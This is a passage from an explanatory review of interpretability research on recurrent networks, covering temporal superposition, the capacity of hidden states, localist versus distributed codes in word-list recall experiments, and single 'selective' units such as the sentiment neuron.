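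The terms with p² matter less as inputs become sparser. In most of the experiments, the nonzero values were uniform between 0 and 1, which gives μ = 1/2 and ν = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the weight on each pair of ages in the third term is less than 1% of the weight on each square in the second. Both p² terms also vanish if the inputs have a mean of zero. Exact collisions like the zero state still occur in that case, and the formula does not rule them out because it averages over all histories.

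The predicted error closely matched the measured error of a two-unit network as it learned a delay of 3. Early in training, all the network's feature directions turned towards the readout. They then spread apart in order of age, and the error fell in steps.

### Spirals and the space opposite the readout

The linear networks learned a spiral, like the one in the example. Each step rotates and shortens an input's vector, so old inputs fade gradually. To check whether a spiral was the best solution or just one that training happened to reach, Sharma and colleagues trained two-unit networks with Wₕ restricted to different kinds of motion, including spirals, straight decay and growth. For delays of 2 and 4, each at three levels of sparsity, a shrinking spiral always had the lowest error.

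A ReLU on the output changes the best spiral. The network outputs 0 whenever the hidden state points away from the readout, so half of the space becomes free of projection interference. Ideally, the network should keep all inputs of the wrong age in that half and move each one out only when the network has to recall it.

One of the best networks for a delay of 3 had a ReLU only on its output and learned from inputs of which 10% were nonzero. It turned its state by about 90° per step, or 270° over the whole delay, and shrank it by a factor of 0.47. If the readout of such a spiral ignores a brand-new input, then an input of 1 gives these values before the ReLU:

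| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

After the ReLU, only the correct answer and a 5% echo four steps later remain. This works very well for isolated inputs. But if another input of 1 arrives two steps after the first, it has age 1 when the first should be recalled, and the sum is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the answer is lost. With dense inputs, this would happen all the time.

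Sharma and colleagues suspect that this kind of loss explains why networks trained on dense inputs behave differently. In those networks, the directions from age 0 to age k span only about 90°, nearly the same as in a network without the ReLU. As inputs become sparser, the angle rises to about 270°. For a delay of 7, they trained 1,000 networks at each of 200 sparsity levels, averaged the best 50 at each level, and found that the angle changed abruptly.

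Their individual solutions are less tidy. For sparse inputs, most of the angles lie between 230° and 275°, but one is 180°. Longer delays also seem to require sparser inputs before the change occurs. When 30% of inputs were nonzero, the best networks for delays of 2 and 3 spanned about 270°, but the best network for a delay of 7 spanned only 107°. This makes sense because a longer delay leaves more time for other inputs to arrive and interfere with the answer.

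These networks still have linear recurrence, as do many recent models for long sequences, known as state space models. They forget smoothly, because an input only shrinks by a constant factor per step on average. A linear network could make an input vanish completely, but with two units this would have to happen within two steps, which is too early for a delay of 2 or more.

Adding a ReLU to the recurrence makes sharp forgetting possible. The update becomes

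hₜ = Wₓxₜ + Wₕ ReLU(hₜ₋₁)

If an input's contribution is negative in both units, the ReLU sets it to zero and the input disappears at the next step. With sparse inputs, the best of these networks kept all inputs from fewer than k steps ago in the interference-free half, moved the input from k steps ago out of that half, and then dropped that input.

Like tanh, this ReLU gives the hidden state a privileged basis. In these networks, the inputs still needed for recall often lie where both units are positive. The features therefore have a particular relationship to the units, but not a localist one, because each unit responds to inputs of several ages.

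### Whole features disappear as the delay grows

A network that receives several numbers at each step has to divide its capacity between different inputs and different ages. Sharma and colleagues gave networks with two units and ReLU recurrence five inputs of slightly decreasing importance, and increased the delay:

| Delay k | Inputs the network keeps | Feature directions in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
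| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without a delay, the result is the pentagon. With a delay of 3, keeping a second input would take eight directions. The network drops that input entirely, even though four directions leave some room.

This all-or-none pattern follows from the task. Remembering an input for only two of the three steps needed does not improve any answer, and it interferes with other inputs in the meantime. Training therefore favours keeping an input for the full delay or not at all. The network usually kept the most important input, though it sometimes kept another by chance. Searching for the unit that holds a missing input would fail because the network no longer represents that input, not because the information is hard to find.

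Two-unit networks are easy to draw but unusually small, so the experiments also included larger ones. With 10 inputs and a delay of 2, a network needs 30 feature directions. The network with two units kept two of the inputs. Five units kept many more, with some interference, and ten units kept all ten with almost none. In the ten-unit network, nearly all the feature directions for the wrong age or the wrong input had a negative effect on the readout, and the ReLU removed that effect.

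The largest test had 100 units and 75 inputs, again with a delay of 2, so there were 225 directions. In all 1,000 networks, inputs that were not yet due, or no longer due, had a negative average effect on the readouts. In the networks with the lowest errors, inputs that were due had a positive average effect. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the smaller tests provide, because an average can be negative even if many individual effects are positive. The averages for inputs that were due also reached only about 0.06, whereas perfect recall of all 75 inputs would give 1, so even the best of these networks seem to have been far from recalling everything.

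Some of the 1,000 networks did not develop a positive average. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the ReLU blocked the learning signal, since the problem disappeared when they used a variant that lets small negative values through.

The drawings of spirals and half-spaces also come from the best of many training runs. Each setting had 1,000 two-unit networks. Depending on the setting, 8% to 31% of those with ReLU recurrence met a rough test for the predicted arrangement, as did 11% to 31% of the linear networks and 21% to 54% of those with a ReLU only on the output. Two-unit networks are known to be hard to train, so larger ones may do better. Still, the theory describes the best solutions better than it describes typical trained networks.

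### How much a hidden state can hold

It was already known that, for dense inputs, a linear readout can recover at most as many independent past inputs as there are hidden units. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) asked how many bits a recurrent network can hold when the inputs are symbols, such as letters.

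In their scheme, each symbol has a random vector with one entry per hidden unit. At every step, the network multiplies its state by a recurrent matrix that acts much like a rotation in many dimensions, and adds the vector for the new symbol. To retrieve the symbol from K steps ago:

1. Multiply the state by the inverse of the recurrent matrix K times. This restores that symbol's vector to its original form but leaves the others scrambled.
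2. Compare the result with the vector for every possible symbol.
3. Choose the one that matches best.

The other stored symbols act as noise, called crosstalk. With N units and M stored symbols, the right match exceeds the wrong ones by about √(N/M) standard deviations. If 10,000 units store 400 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the margin is 5 standard deviations, and Frady and colleagues' approximation for reliable recall predicts about 99.5% correct answers. This is only just superposition in the strict sense, because 27 symbols at 400 ages make 10,800 feature directions in 10,000 dimensions.

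The 400 characters contain about 1,900 bits, or 0.19 bit per unit. Storing more characters raises the total, although each one becomes less reliable. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of about half a bit per unit, and several existing models with different kinds of random vectors had the same limit. A network that learned its vectors by training did no better.

Localisation by single units would fail in such a network, because every symbol is spread over all 10,000 units. Setting 100 of them to zero just before recall would reduce the margin by only about half a percent, but in the two-unit spiral, losing one unit at the wrong moment erases the input. Both networks use a rotating recurrent matrix and overlapping directions, so the difference comes from the number of units per stored item.

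If the recurrent matrix preserves the length of the state, every old symbol remains at full strength, and a long enough sequence makes all of them unreadable. Frady and colleagues show that the network can avoid this if old symbols fade, either because the weights shrink the state or because the units saturate. The network then works as a buffer for recent symbols. Slower fading improves recall of distant symbols but adds noise to recent ones. The same trade-off applies to the linear spirals.

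Half a bit per unit and one input per unit measure different kinds of capacity. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have discussed as "capacity", including the number of features per dimension and the number of messages that can be distinguished from a noisy state. With unlimited precision, a single unit could hold any number of bits, just as the packed code held two variables in one unit. A limit in bits therefore depends on the noise, which here comes from the other stored symbols.

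Capacity also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, if a fixed linear map must recover every combination of up to m active features, the number of hidden units must grow almost as fast as m². If the decoder instead searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the state, the number of units only has to grow roughly in proportion to m. A linear probe may therefore recover fewer features than the hidden state contains.

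### Inputs that tend to occur together

The theory of temporal superposition assumes that each input is independent of the others, which is rarely true of speech or text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied how correlations change superposition, using networks without memory. The network had the same design as the one that produced the pentagon. It received a list of the words, out of 10,000 common ones, that occurred in a passage of text, and had to reproduce the list through a much smaller hidden layer.

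Interference between features is noise when they are independent, but it can help when they are correlated. For example, "Christmas" often occurs in the same passages as "December", so a network will usually be more accurate if "December" raises its estimate for "Christmas". If the passage mentions all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

The words associated with the Beatles are a more extreme case. They are too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network could barely reproduce one of them when it appeared alone, but in real passages it recovered more than half of their variance. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the estimate. The ReLU and a negative bias prevented false alarms in passages that contained similar words but not the target.

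Correlations also affect how the directions are arranged. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because each month tends to occur in the same passages as its neighbours. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were at right angles. Correlated features vary mostly along a few common patterns, so a linear network can recover most of their variance by keeping only those patterns. It could not recover independent features this well if they outnumbered their dimensions.

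Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful interference when the hidden layer was very small or when training penalised large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, while keeping only the common patterns needs much smaller weights. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In a network with 800 hidden units, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

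These results show that overlaps between concepts don't all mean the same thing for localisation. In the pentagon, the overlap is a side effect of limited space, and the network would do better without it. But the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct the text. Removing the direction for "December" would probably also make the network worse at reconstructing "Christmas", and an experimenter would be wrong to treat that as accidental damage.

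Prieto and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, but the same reasoning should apply to inputs that resemble their neighbours in time. The readout of the 60° spiral picks up inputs of ages 2 and 4 as well as age 3. If the signal changes slowly, all three have nearly the same value, so the leaks from ages 2 and 4 push the output in roughly the right direction.

### Recall, computation and linear features

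Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity in time may be a strong assumption. Most of a network's possible features are plausibly absent at any given moment, but the theory also assumes that hardly any nonzero inputs arrive while the network remembers an earlier one. If 1% of inputs are nonzero, about 5% of the nonzero inputs arrive within five steps of the previous nonzero input. If 10% are nonzero, about 40% do.

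The k-delay task also requires only recall, whereas most tasks require a network to combine what it remembers. Shi and colleagues report that computing with features can require many more units than storing them. For certain families of yes-or-no features, the number of units needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but the number needed to compute every function in the family grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of features.

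Whether the delay is fixed also matters. In another experiment, the delay varied randomly between 0 and 10 steps, and a cue marked when the network should start answering. In many of the networks, the representation of an input then shrank along a line as the input aged, keeping its direction instead of following a spiral. This is consistent with the finding that random delays keep memories in the same units. Sharma and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because two units cannot perform this task perfectly.

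The theory's most basic assumption is that each feature has a direction. For linear recurrence, this follows from the sum for hₜ. With a ReLU in the recurrence, it is guaranteed only if at most one nonzero input is present at a time. Doubling that input then doubles its contribution to the hidden state at every later step. A second input can change which units the ReLU sets to zero, and the first input's contribution may then change direction. The theory is therefore exact only for very sparse inputs, where the network has little to remember at any one time.

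## Selective units in networks that recall lists of words

The theory of temporal superposition works best when a network rarely has to remember two inputs at once. A network that repeats a list of words must instead remember every word until the list ends. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that this demand leads networks to dedicate hidden units to individual letters or words, and some of the recurrent networks they trained developed such localist units. However, an attempt to reproduce one of their experiments found none, so it is doubtful that the demand alone is enough.

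### Two pairs of patterns, one blend

Frank Rosenblatt described the underlying problem in 1961, with an example that Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, retells. A network has four hidden units, which respond to a triangle, a square, anything at the top of the picture and anything at the bottom. Each object therefore activates two units:

| Object | Triangle unit | Square unit | Top unit | Bottom unit |
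|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of these two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square at the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of these two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code works for one object at a time. With two objects, the patterns add up to the same blend for both scenes, so no computation on that blend can distinguish them. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe, and usually cite a 1986 chapter by Christoph von der Malsburg. "Superposition" here means co-activation, or holding several items in the same units at once, and doesn't imply more features than dimensions. A localist code, with one unit for each of the four objects, would avoid the problem with the same number of units.

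Whether a blend of overlapping patterns is ambiguous depends on the particular patterns and on how finely the units' activity can vary. Suppose four items have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The six possible pairs have six different sums, so the pair can always be identified from the sum. But if the units can only be on or off, three of the six pairs produce the same state, (1, 1, 1, 0).

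### Recalling letters in order

The word-list experiments grew out of a model of short-term memory that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published in 2006. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* as a recurrent network with 200 hidden units and 27 inputs, one for each letter of the alphabet and one to cue recall. The network received letters one at a time, held them all in the same hidden units, and then had to output them in order.

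Botvinick and Plaut reported that the network used a distributed code. They accepted that blends can be ambiguous, but argued that the network had learned to favour the sequences most likely in its training, which resolved enough of the ambiguity to match human performance.

Bowers thought this solution would make a network bad at recalling anything new, because the network would treat every ambiguous blend as something familiar. People, however, can easily repeat a few made-up words such as "blip, blap". The evidence in 2009 was mixed. Bowers and two colleagues trained a version of the network on 25 letters, each represented by five active inputs, and it nearly always failed on lists that contained a new letter. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could also recall the last one. Bowers's group got a similar result after training a network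 on 500 of 600 syllables. The successful networks had much larger vocabularies, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody had checked what kind of code those networks used.

### More words at once, more localist units

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and his co-authors reported that a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once learned localist units for letters and words, and that the number of these units grew with the number of words.

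According to Martin, the words had three letters from an artificial alphabet of ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants. Each network had 200 hidden units and one output for each word in its vocabulary, and trained on lists of a single length. After receiving a list, the network had to switch on the outputs for all the words in it, in any order.

To decide whether a unit was localist, the researchers compared its activations for words that contain a given letter with its activations for words that do not. If the two sets of activations do not overlap, the unit's selectivity is the gap between them, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. They counted a unit as localist if the gap was above 0.5. The same measure works for single words, by comparing one word with all the others.

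With a vocabulary of 30 words, many units responded to a single word. In the hardest condition, with lists of seven words and overlapping input patterns, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit of their own. A vocabulary of 300 words leaves too few units for this, and the networks developed units for letters instead:

| Words per list | Accuracy | Average number of localist letter units |
|---|---|---|
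| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The first row has no such units, which supports the co-activation explanation, since a network that holds only one word has no blend to resolve. The last row fits less well because, as Martin points out, the networks under the most pressure got most of their lists wrong, so their localist units did not overcome the catastrophe. He also notes that the researchers recorded the units only while the network held a single word. A unit that responds to "n" in the first word of a list might respond to something else by the fifth.

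### Which networks can recall new words

In the 2015 study, Bowers and colleagues again tested recall in order, this time with words from the same alphabet. Each word activated three of 30 letter inputs, and the network had to reproduce those letters at its outputs, so it could in principle recall words it had never received. They trained one network on 30 of the 1,000 possible words and another on 300, with lists of up to nine words. They trained each network until it recalled half of its lists of six familiar words, which took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one.

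The network with the small vocabulary could hardly recall any new words, while the other did almost as well on new words as on familiar ones. Perhaps 30 words are simply too few for a network to discover that words consist of letters. As a control, the researchers trained the same networks on one word at a time, for a million trials. The results of all four conditions were:

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity above 0.1 |
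|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30 words | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 words | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 |
| Single words | 30 words | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 words | 100% | 0 |

(The figures for single words refer to the recall of one new word, which is much easier than recalling a list.)

Thirty words were therefore enough for the network to learn a lot about letters, as long as it did not have to hold several words at once. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the first network learned a distributed code and relied on a bias towards familiar words, as Botvinick and Plaut had described. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend for such a bias to help, so the network learned localist units for letters instead. In their view, the ability to recall new words was a side effect of this change.

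The 33 selective units covered 23 of the 30 letters. Unit 18, for example, was close to 1 for words with a "k" and close to 0 for most others. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, only 14 letters had a unit. Five repetitions of the experiment gave an average of 12.4 units at the stricter threshold and 23.8 at the looser one. Selective units again appeared only after training on lists from the large vocabulary, and even then the network had no localist unit for about half of the letters at the stricter threshold.

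Bowers and colleagues also re-ran the older models to test their account. The two that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 units above 0.5, and the two that had learned only letters had none.

The network with the most selective units had also trained for longest, so long training might explain the selectivity. To check this, the researchers made the single-word task harder by using fewer hidden units. With only ten, the network needed 10 million trials, not far below the 15 million for lists, but no unit reached a selectivity of 0.5. This is a good argument that long training alone does not produce localist units.

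### Removing one unit out of 200

If a unit represents the letter "k", removing it should prevent the network from recalling words with a "k" without affecting its recall of other words. Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 selective units in turn and tested the network on all 1,000 words, one at a time.

Removing one of the 29 units that were more active when their letter was present made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words with that letter, and left about 99% of other words unaffected. This prediction therefore held almost perfectly for the other words, but only partly for words with the letter. A 25% failure rate is a large effect for one unit out of 200, but the effect varied widely. Removing one unit for "i" made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing another unit for "i" caused no failures.

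In this network, selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. The unit that mattered had a selectivity of 0.42, while the one that did not had 0.99, nearly the maximum. In the study's full table, the 14 units with a selectivity of at least 0.5 caused failures on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units.

Bowers and colleagues suggest that some units were spare copies that could take over when another was missing. But the two units for "i" were not interchangeable, since the highly selective one did not make up for the loss of the other. The network could also do without its only selective unit for "x", and the researchers accept that the network probably had a distributed code for "x" as well.

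The other four units were less active when their letter was present. One of them had low activity for words with a "v", and removing it made the network fail on 97% of the words without a "v". Removing a unit has the same effect as fixing it at 0, and this unit's activity is normally near 0 when the word has a "v". The knockout therefore falsely indicated a "v" in almost every word. From the knockout alone, almost every word would seem to depend on this unit, although recordings suggest that it detects "v". Bowers and colleagues decided not to count these four units as localist.

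It is also debatable whether the other 29 deserve the name. Martin thinks a partial loss of accuracy is to be expected from a distributed code in which some units are more selective than others. Bowers and colleagues reply that no sensible localist theory claims a single unit is indispensable, since a brain would need many copies of each. This is reasonable, but it means that removing one unit without harm can hardly count against the theory. A fairer test would be to remove all the units selective for a letter at once. If the network still recalled the letter, the remaining units would have to hold enough information to recall it.

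Another reason to think that letter units cannot be the whole solution is that different lists can activate the same units. Suppose a network has a perfect on/off unit for every letter, and it receives "bop" and "can". The lists "ban, cop", "bap, con" and "bon, cap" would activate exactly the same units. This is Rosenblatt's problem with letters in place of shapes and positions. A network that recalls the right list must also record which letters belong together, perhaps by activating the units for earlier words' letters less strongly or by using other units. Bowers and colleagues recorded only from networks that held one word, so their recordings cannot show how this happens.

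### An attempt to reproduce the result

Martin, who has published with Bowers, rebuilt the 2014 experiment in newer software. With the settings closest to the original, his networks failed to learn the task. Ivan Vankov, who had run the original simulations, suggested that the learning algorithm and the starting weights might matter. Martin replaced the algorithm and tried two kinds of starting weights, one with the same large values as the original. He then repeated the experiment with LSTMs.

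His networks recalled lists at least as well as the originals, but none of their units reached the threshold of 0.5 for a letter or a word. The hardest condition was lists of seven words from a vocabulary of 300:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of letter units |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2014 | 20% | 28 with a gap above 0.5 |
| Simple recurrent, small starting weights | 29% | 1.2 with any gap |
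| Simple recurrent, large starting weights | 36% | 0.1 with any gap |
| LSTM | 98% | 0 with any gap |

Longer lists did not lead to more selective units either. With the small vocabulary, networks that recalled seven words had about as many selective units as networks that recalled one word.

The LSTM result is the strongest evidence against the claim that co-activation requires localist units. These networks held seven words at once and recalled nearly all of their lists correctly, yet no unit separated words containing a given letter from words without it. However, Martin recorded only the units' outputs, not their memory cells, so some memory cells may still have been selective.

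Martin did find less selective units in the networks with 30 words, and recorded them at every step. Only about a third kept the same preference throughout a list. A label that fits a unit at one step can therefore be wrong at the next, as in the networks whose memories moved between units.

Many of these weakly selective units were not a result of learning. Martin measured untrained networks with large starting weights and found an average of 35 to 42 units that responded more to one word than to any other by a margin of more than 0.1, compared with 40 to 45 after training. The average number of letter units, counting gaps of any size, was 22 to 29 before training and 25 to 28 after it. With only three words for each letter, a letter's words can draw the strongest responses partly by luck, and random input weights make units respond more to some letters than to others.

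The original networks with 300 words must have learned their letter units, because chance cannot explain them. Each letter occurs in 30 of the words, and Martin puts the probability that a given letter's words would all end up together at one end of a random ranking at about 10⁻⁴¹. He suspects that large starting weights made this solution easier to reach, though his own networks with large weights did not find it. His results show that a network can learn to recall several words at once without localist units, but they do not refute the 2014 findings, because he could not reproduce the original training exactly. He did not repeat the 2015 experiment, in which networks had to recall words in order.

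### How selective a unit has to be

Much of this dispute depends on the threshold. The network with 33 selective units at a threshold of 0.1 has 14 at 0.5. The measure is also strict because one word in the wrong place can remove the gap, however well the unit separates all the others. Other common measures are too lenient.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, a network without recurrence that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One measure, precision, takes the 60 photographs that activate a unit most and asks what share of them belongs to a single class. Another compares the unit's average activation for a class, μ_A, with its average for everything else, μ_B:

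(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Both measures can be close to 1 for a unit that misses most of its class. One unit had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed them. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 photographs of monarchs in the data, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Its score on the second measure was 0.92, so the average monarch activated the unit 24 times as much as the average photograph of anything else, but this score does not measure how many monarchs activated it that strongly.

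Lowering the threshold detects more monarch butterflies but also produces many false alarms. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the photographs that activated the unit above that threshold showed something else. This is partly because fewer than 2 in 1,000 photographs in the data show monarchs, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more errors than correct detections.

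Gale and colleagues found no localist units in the hidden layers they tested. In the best case, 8% of the photographs in a class activated a unit more than any photograph from another class did. They concede that what counts as a detector is a matter of terminology, and suggest it would be reasonable to require more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

The contrast with the word-list networks fits Bowers's explanation, since AlexNet handles one photograph at a time and never has to keep several apart. But Gale and colleagues also note that the recurrent networks were far smaller than AlexNet. A perfect gap is also much easier to achieve for letters, because a "k" in the word lists always has the same input pattern, whereas photographs of butterflies vary in many ways.

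Selective units can also form without co-activation. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks without recurrence to sort strings of 500 binary digits into ten classes. All members of a class shared a block of ones, and the rest of each string was random. Although the networks received one string at a time, up to about 10% of their hidden units separated one class from all the others. (The required gap was only 0.05, but most units exceeded it.) These units disappeared when random changes to the shared block removed about 40% of its ones. Their average number per network rose from 18 without dropout to 74 at a dropout rate of 90%. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that having several selective units for each class protects a network against the noise from dropout.

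The argument about definitions is older than these experiments. In 2010, Plaut and James McClelland published a critique of what they called Bowers's attempt to revive the "grandmother cell", a neuron that stands for one particular person or thing. They had argued in 2000 that the structure of a task determines what kind of code a network learns. Martin interprets the word-list results similarly. He thinks a difficult task may lead a network to use more selective units without switching from a distributed code to a localist one.

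### Dense letters and sparse words

The theory of superposition in the strict sense, from Elhage and colleagues, holds that networks can benefit from storing more features than they have dimensions if those features rarely occur together. A list of words can break this condition, so the theory does not contradict the superposition catastrophe, in which overlapping patterns make memories unreadable.

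How badly it breaks the condition depends on what the features are. In the artificial alphabet, letters are sparse in single words but dense in lists. Each letter occurs in a tenth of all words, so the chance that a given letter occurs somewhere in a list of n words is about 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for a single word and 52% for a list of seven. Two letters from different positions, such as an opening "b" and a closing "n", both occur in 1% of single words but in 27% of lists of seven.

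The single-word network had only ten hidden units for 30 letters. Ten dimensions have room for only ten directions at right angles, so the network used superposition in the strict sense. Because letters were sparse, it still recalled every familiar word and 84% of new ones. Overlaps between letters would do harm much more often in lists, and a network with 200 hidden units does not need them, because it has room for all 30 letters at right angles.

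Whole words are sparse even in lists of seven. With a vocabulary of 300, any one word appears in only 2.3% of lists, and any particular pair in about 0.05%. Words should therefore be able to share units quite successfully, and they did in Martin's LSTMs, which recovered the presence or absence of 300 words from 200 hidden outputs. With fewer outputs than words, the words' directions could not all have been at right angles. An unordered choice of seven words from 300 also takes only about 45 bits, or 0.23 bit per hidden unit, which is less than half the maximum that Frady and colleagues found for random codes.

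Frequent co-activation explains why a network would keep letters in separate directions, but not why those directions would line up with single units. That requires something that favours the unit axes. In the networks of Bowers and colleagues, this could be the S-shaped function applied to each unit separately. Like tanh in the two-variable example, it can encourage a code of one letter per unit but does not require it. Differences in starting weights and learning algorithm could determine whether a particular network develops localist units, which may be why Martin's networks did not.

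This distinction also matters for the claim that localist units allowed the 2015 network to recall new words. To recall a new word, the network needs information about its separate letters, but that information can lie along any directions in the hidden state. The network trained on single words from the large vocabulary recalled new words perfectly without any selective units. After training on lists of 300 words, the network may have done well because it stored letters instead of whole words, and aligning those letters with individual units may have added little. One could test this by fitting a linear probe for each letter in the networks trained on lists and removing the direction it finds. If the network trained on 30 words also lacked usable letter directions, its failure would have more to do with what it stored than with whether the code was localist.

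The list experiments also leave open what happens when a network must combine items that appeared only separately in training. All the networks that held several words were trained to do so from an early stage, so training could adjust their patterns until the blends were readable. A person can keep an apple and a car in mind without having seen the two together. Some models of short-term memory avoid the problem by never activating two items at once. They store a list in the connection weights, or tie each word to a separate code for its position, and reactivate the words one after another. Such a network can use a fully distributed code for its words, and recordings from its hidden units during recall will show only one word at a time.

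## Units that seem to have one job in language and game-playing networks

Hidden units that seem to have a single job also appear outside the word-list experiments, in much larger recurrent networks that learned to predict text or play a game. Some of these units predict a concept very accurately, and changing them changes what the network does. But when researchers looked for the same concept in the rest of the hidden state, they usually found it there too.

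### Quotes, brackets and line lengths

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs of various sizes to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They then took the best LSTMs and coloured passages of text according to the activation of one unit at a time.

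Some of the patterns were easy to interpret. One unit had a high value at the start of each line and decayed with every character until the line ended. Another was on only inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, there were units for comments and for the brackets after "if", and a unit whose activation increased with indentation.

Lines in the *War and Peace* file are about 70 characters long, so counting characters helps a network predict the next line break. The LSTM predicted line breaks better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters. The unit that tracks quotations stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training traced errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such units develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

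In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of units were like these, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512. He could not interpret what a large portion of the others did. He called his conclusions about single units "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

The coloured passages are also weak evidence. They show that a unit tracks quotation marks in the chosen examples, but not how reliably it does so over a whole text. Karpathy and colleagues did not disable any of these units, so the network might have closed its quotations just as well without the quote unit.

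### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) give a more famous example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units for about a month to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict, not to judge whether a review was positive or negative.

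The researchers then tested whether the network had still learned something about sentiment. They ran it on reviews, recorded the final values of its memory cells for each one, and fitted a linear classifier to label each review positive or negative from these values. The classifier gives each unit a weight. To keep the classifier simple, they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives a unit's weight to zero unless the unit improves the predictions enough.

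On one set of film reviews, the classifier matched some older methods after only a dozen or so labelled examples. This suggests that most of the units are irrelevant to the task. When the researchers compared how much each unit contributed, they found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

Radford and colleagues tested this unit on reviews from the film website IMDB. Its final values for positive and negative reviews formed two clearly separated groups. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

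They also fixed the unit's value by hand while the network generated reviews one byte at a time from its own predictions. Fixing it at one end of its range produced positive reviews, and fixing it at the other end produced negative ones. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences. One begins with "Great little item" and then complains that it was hard to attach to a crib.

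This is better evidence than a coloured passage because it shows that the rest of the network responds to the unit, but it does not show that the network depends on the unit.

### Removing the sentiment unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much the other units hold about sentiment. Using Radford and colleagues' trained network, they fitted classifiers to all of its units, to the sentiment unit alone, and to everything except the sentiment unit. The accuracies on four sets of reviews were:

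| Units in the classifier | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point on three of the four sets and rose slightly on the other. On all four, the other units together were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. The difference in accuracy between the sentiment unit alone and all the units was larger on the three sets of short reviews than on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had measured it. On the Stanford reviews, the sentiment unit alone made about 40% more errors than the full classifier.

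Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most beat the sentiment unit. Any one unit has only a 2.4% chance of being in a given set, so one or two spare copies of the sentiment unit could not explain this. Information about sentiment must be spread widely across the hidden state.

Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new copy of the network, and it too developed a unit that strongly predicted sentiment, but with the opposite sign. Something about this architecture and training seems to make such a unit more likely, even though the network stores the same information elsewhere.

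An important limitation of their experiment is that they removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier. The unit stayed active while the network read a review and could influence every other unit at the next step, so some of the sentiment information in the other units may have passed through it. They also trained a new classifier each time, which could give more weight to the remaining units. Knocking out the unit inside the network would leave the network's weights unchanged, so it might do much more damage.

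"The sentiment of the review" may also not be quite the right name for what the network stores. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as tracking local sentiment as the network reads. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units' final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the review still reached 89.13%. The final values therefore depend heavily on the last few words, which usually, but not always, match the rest of the review.

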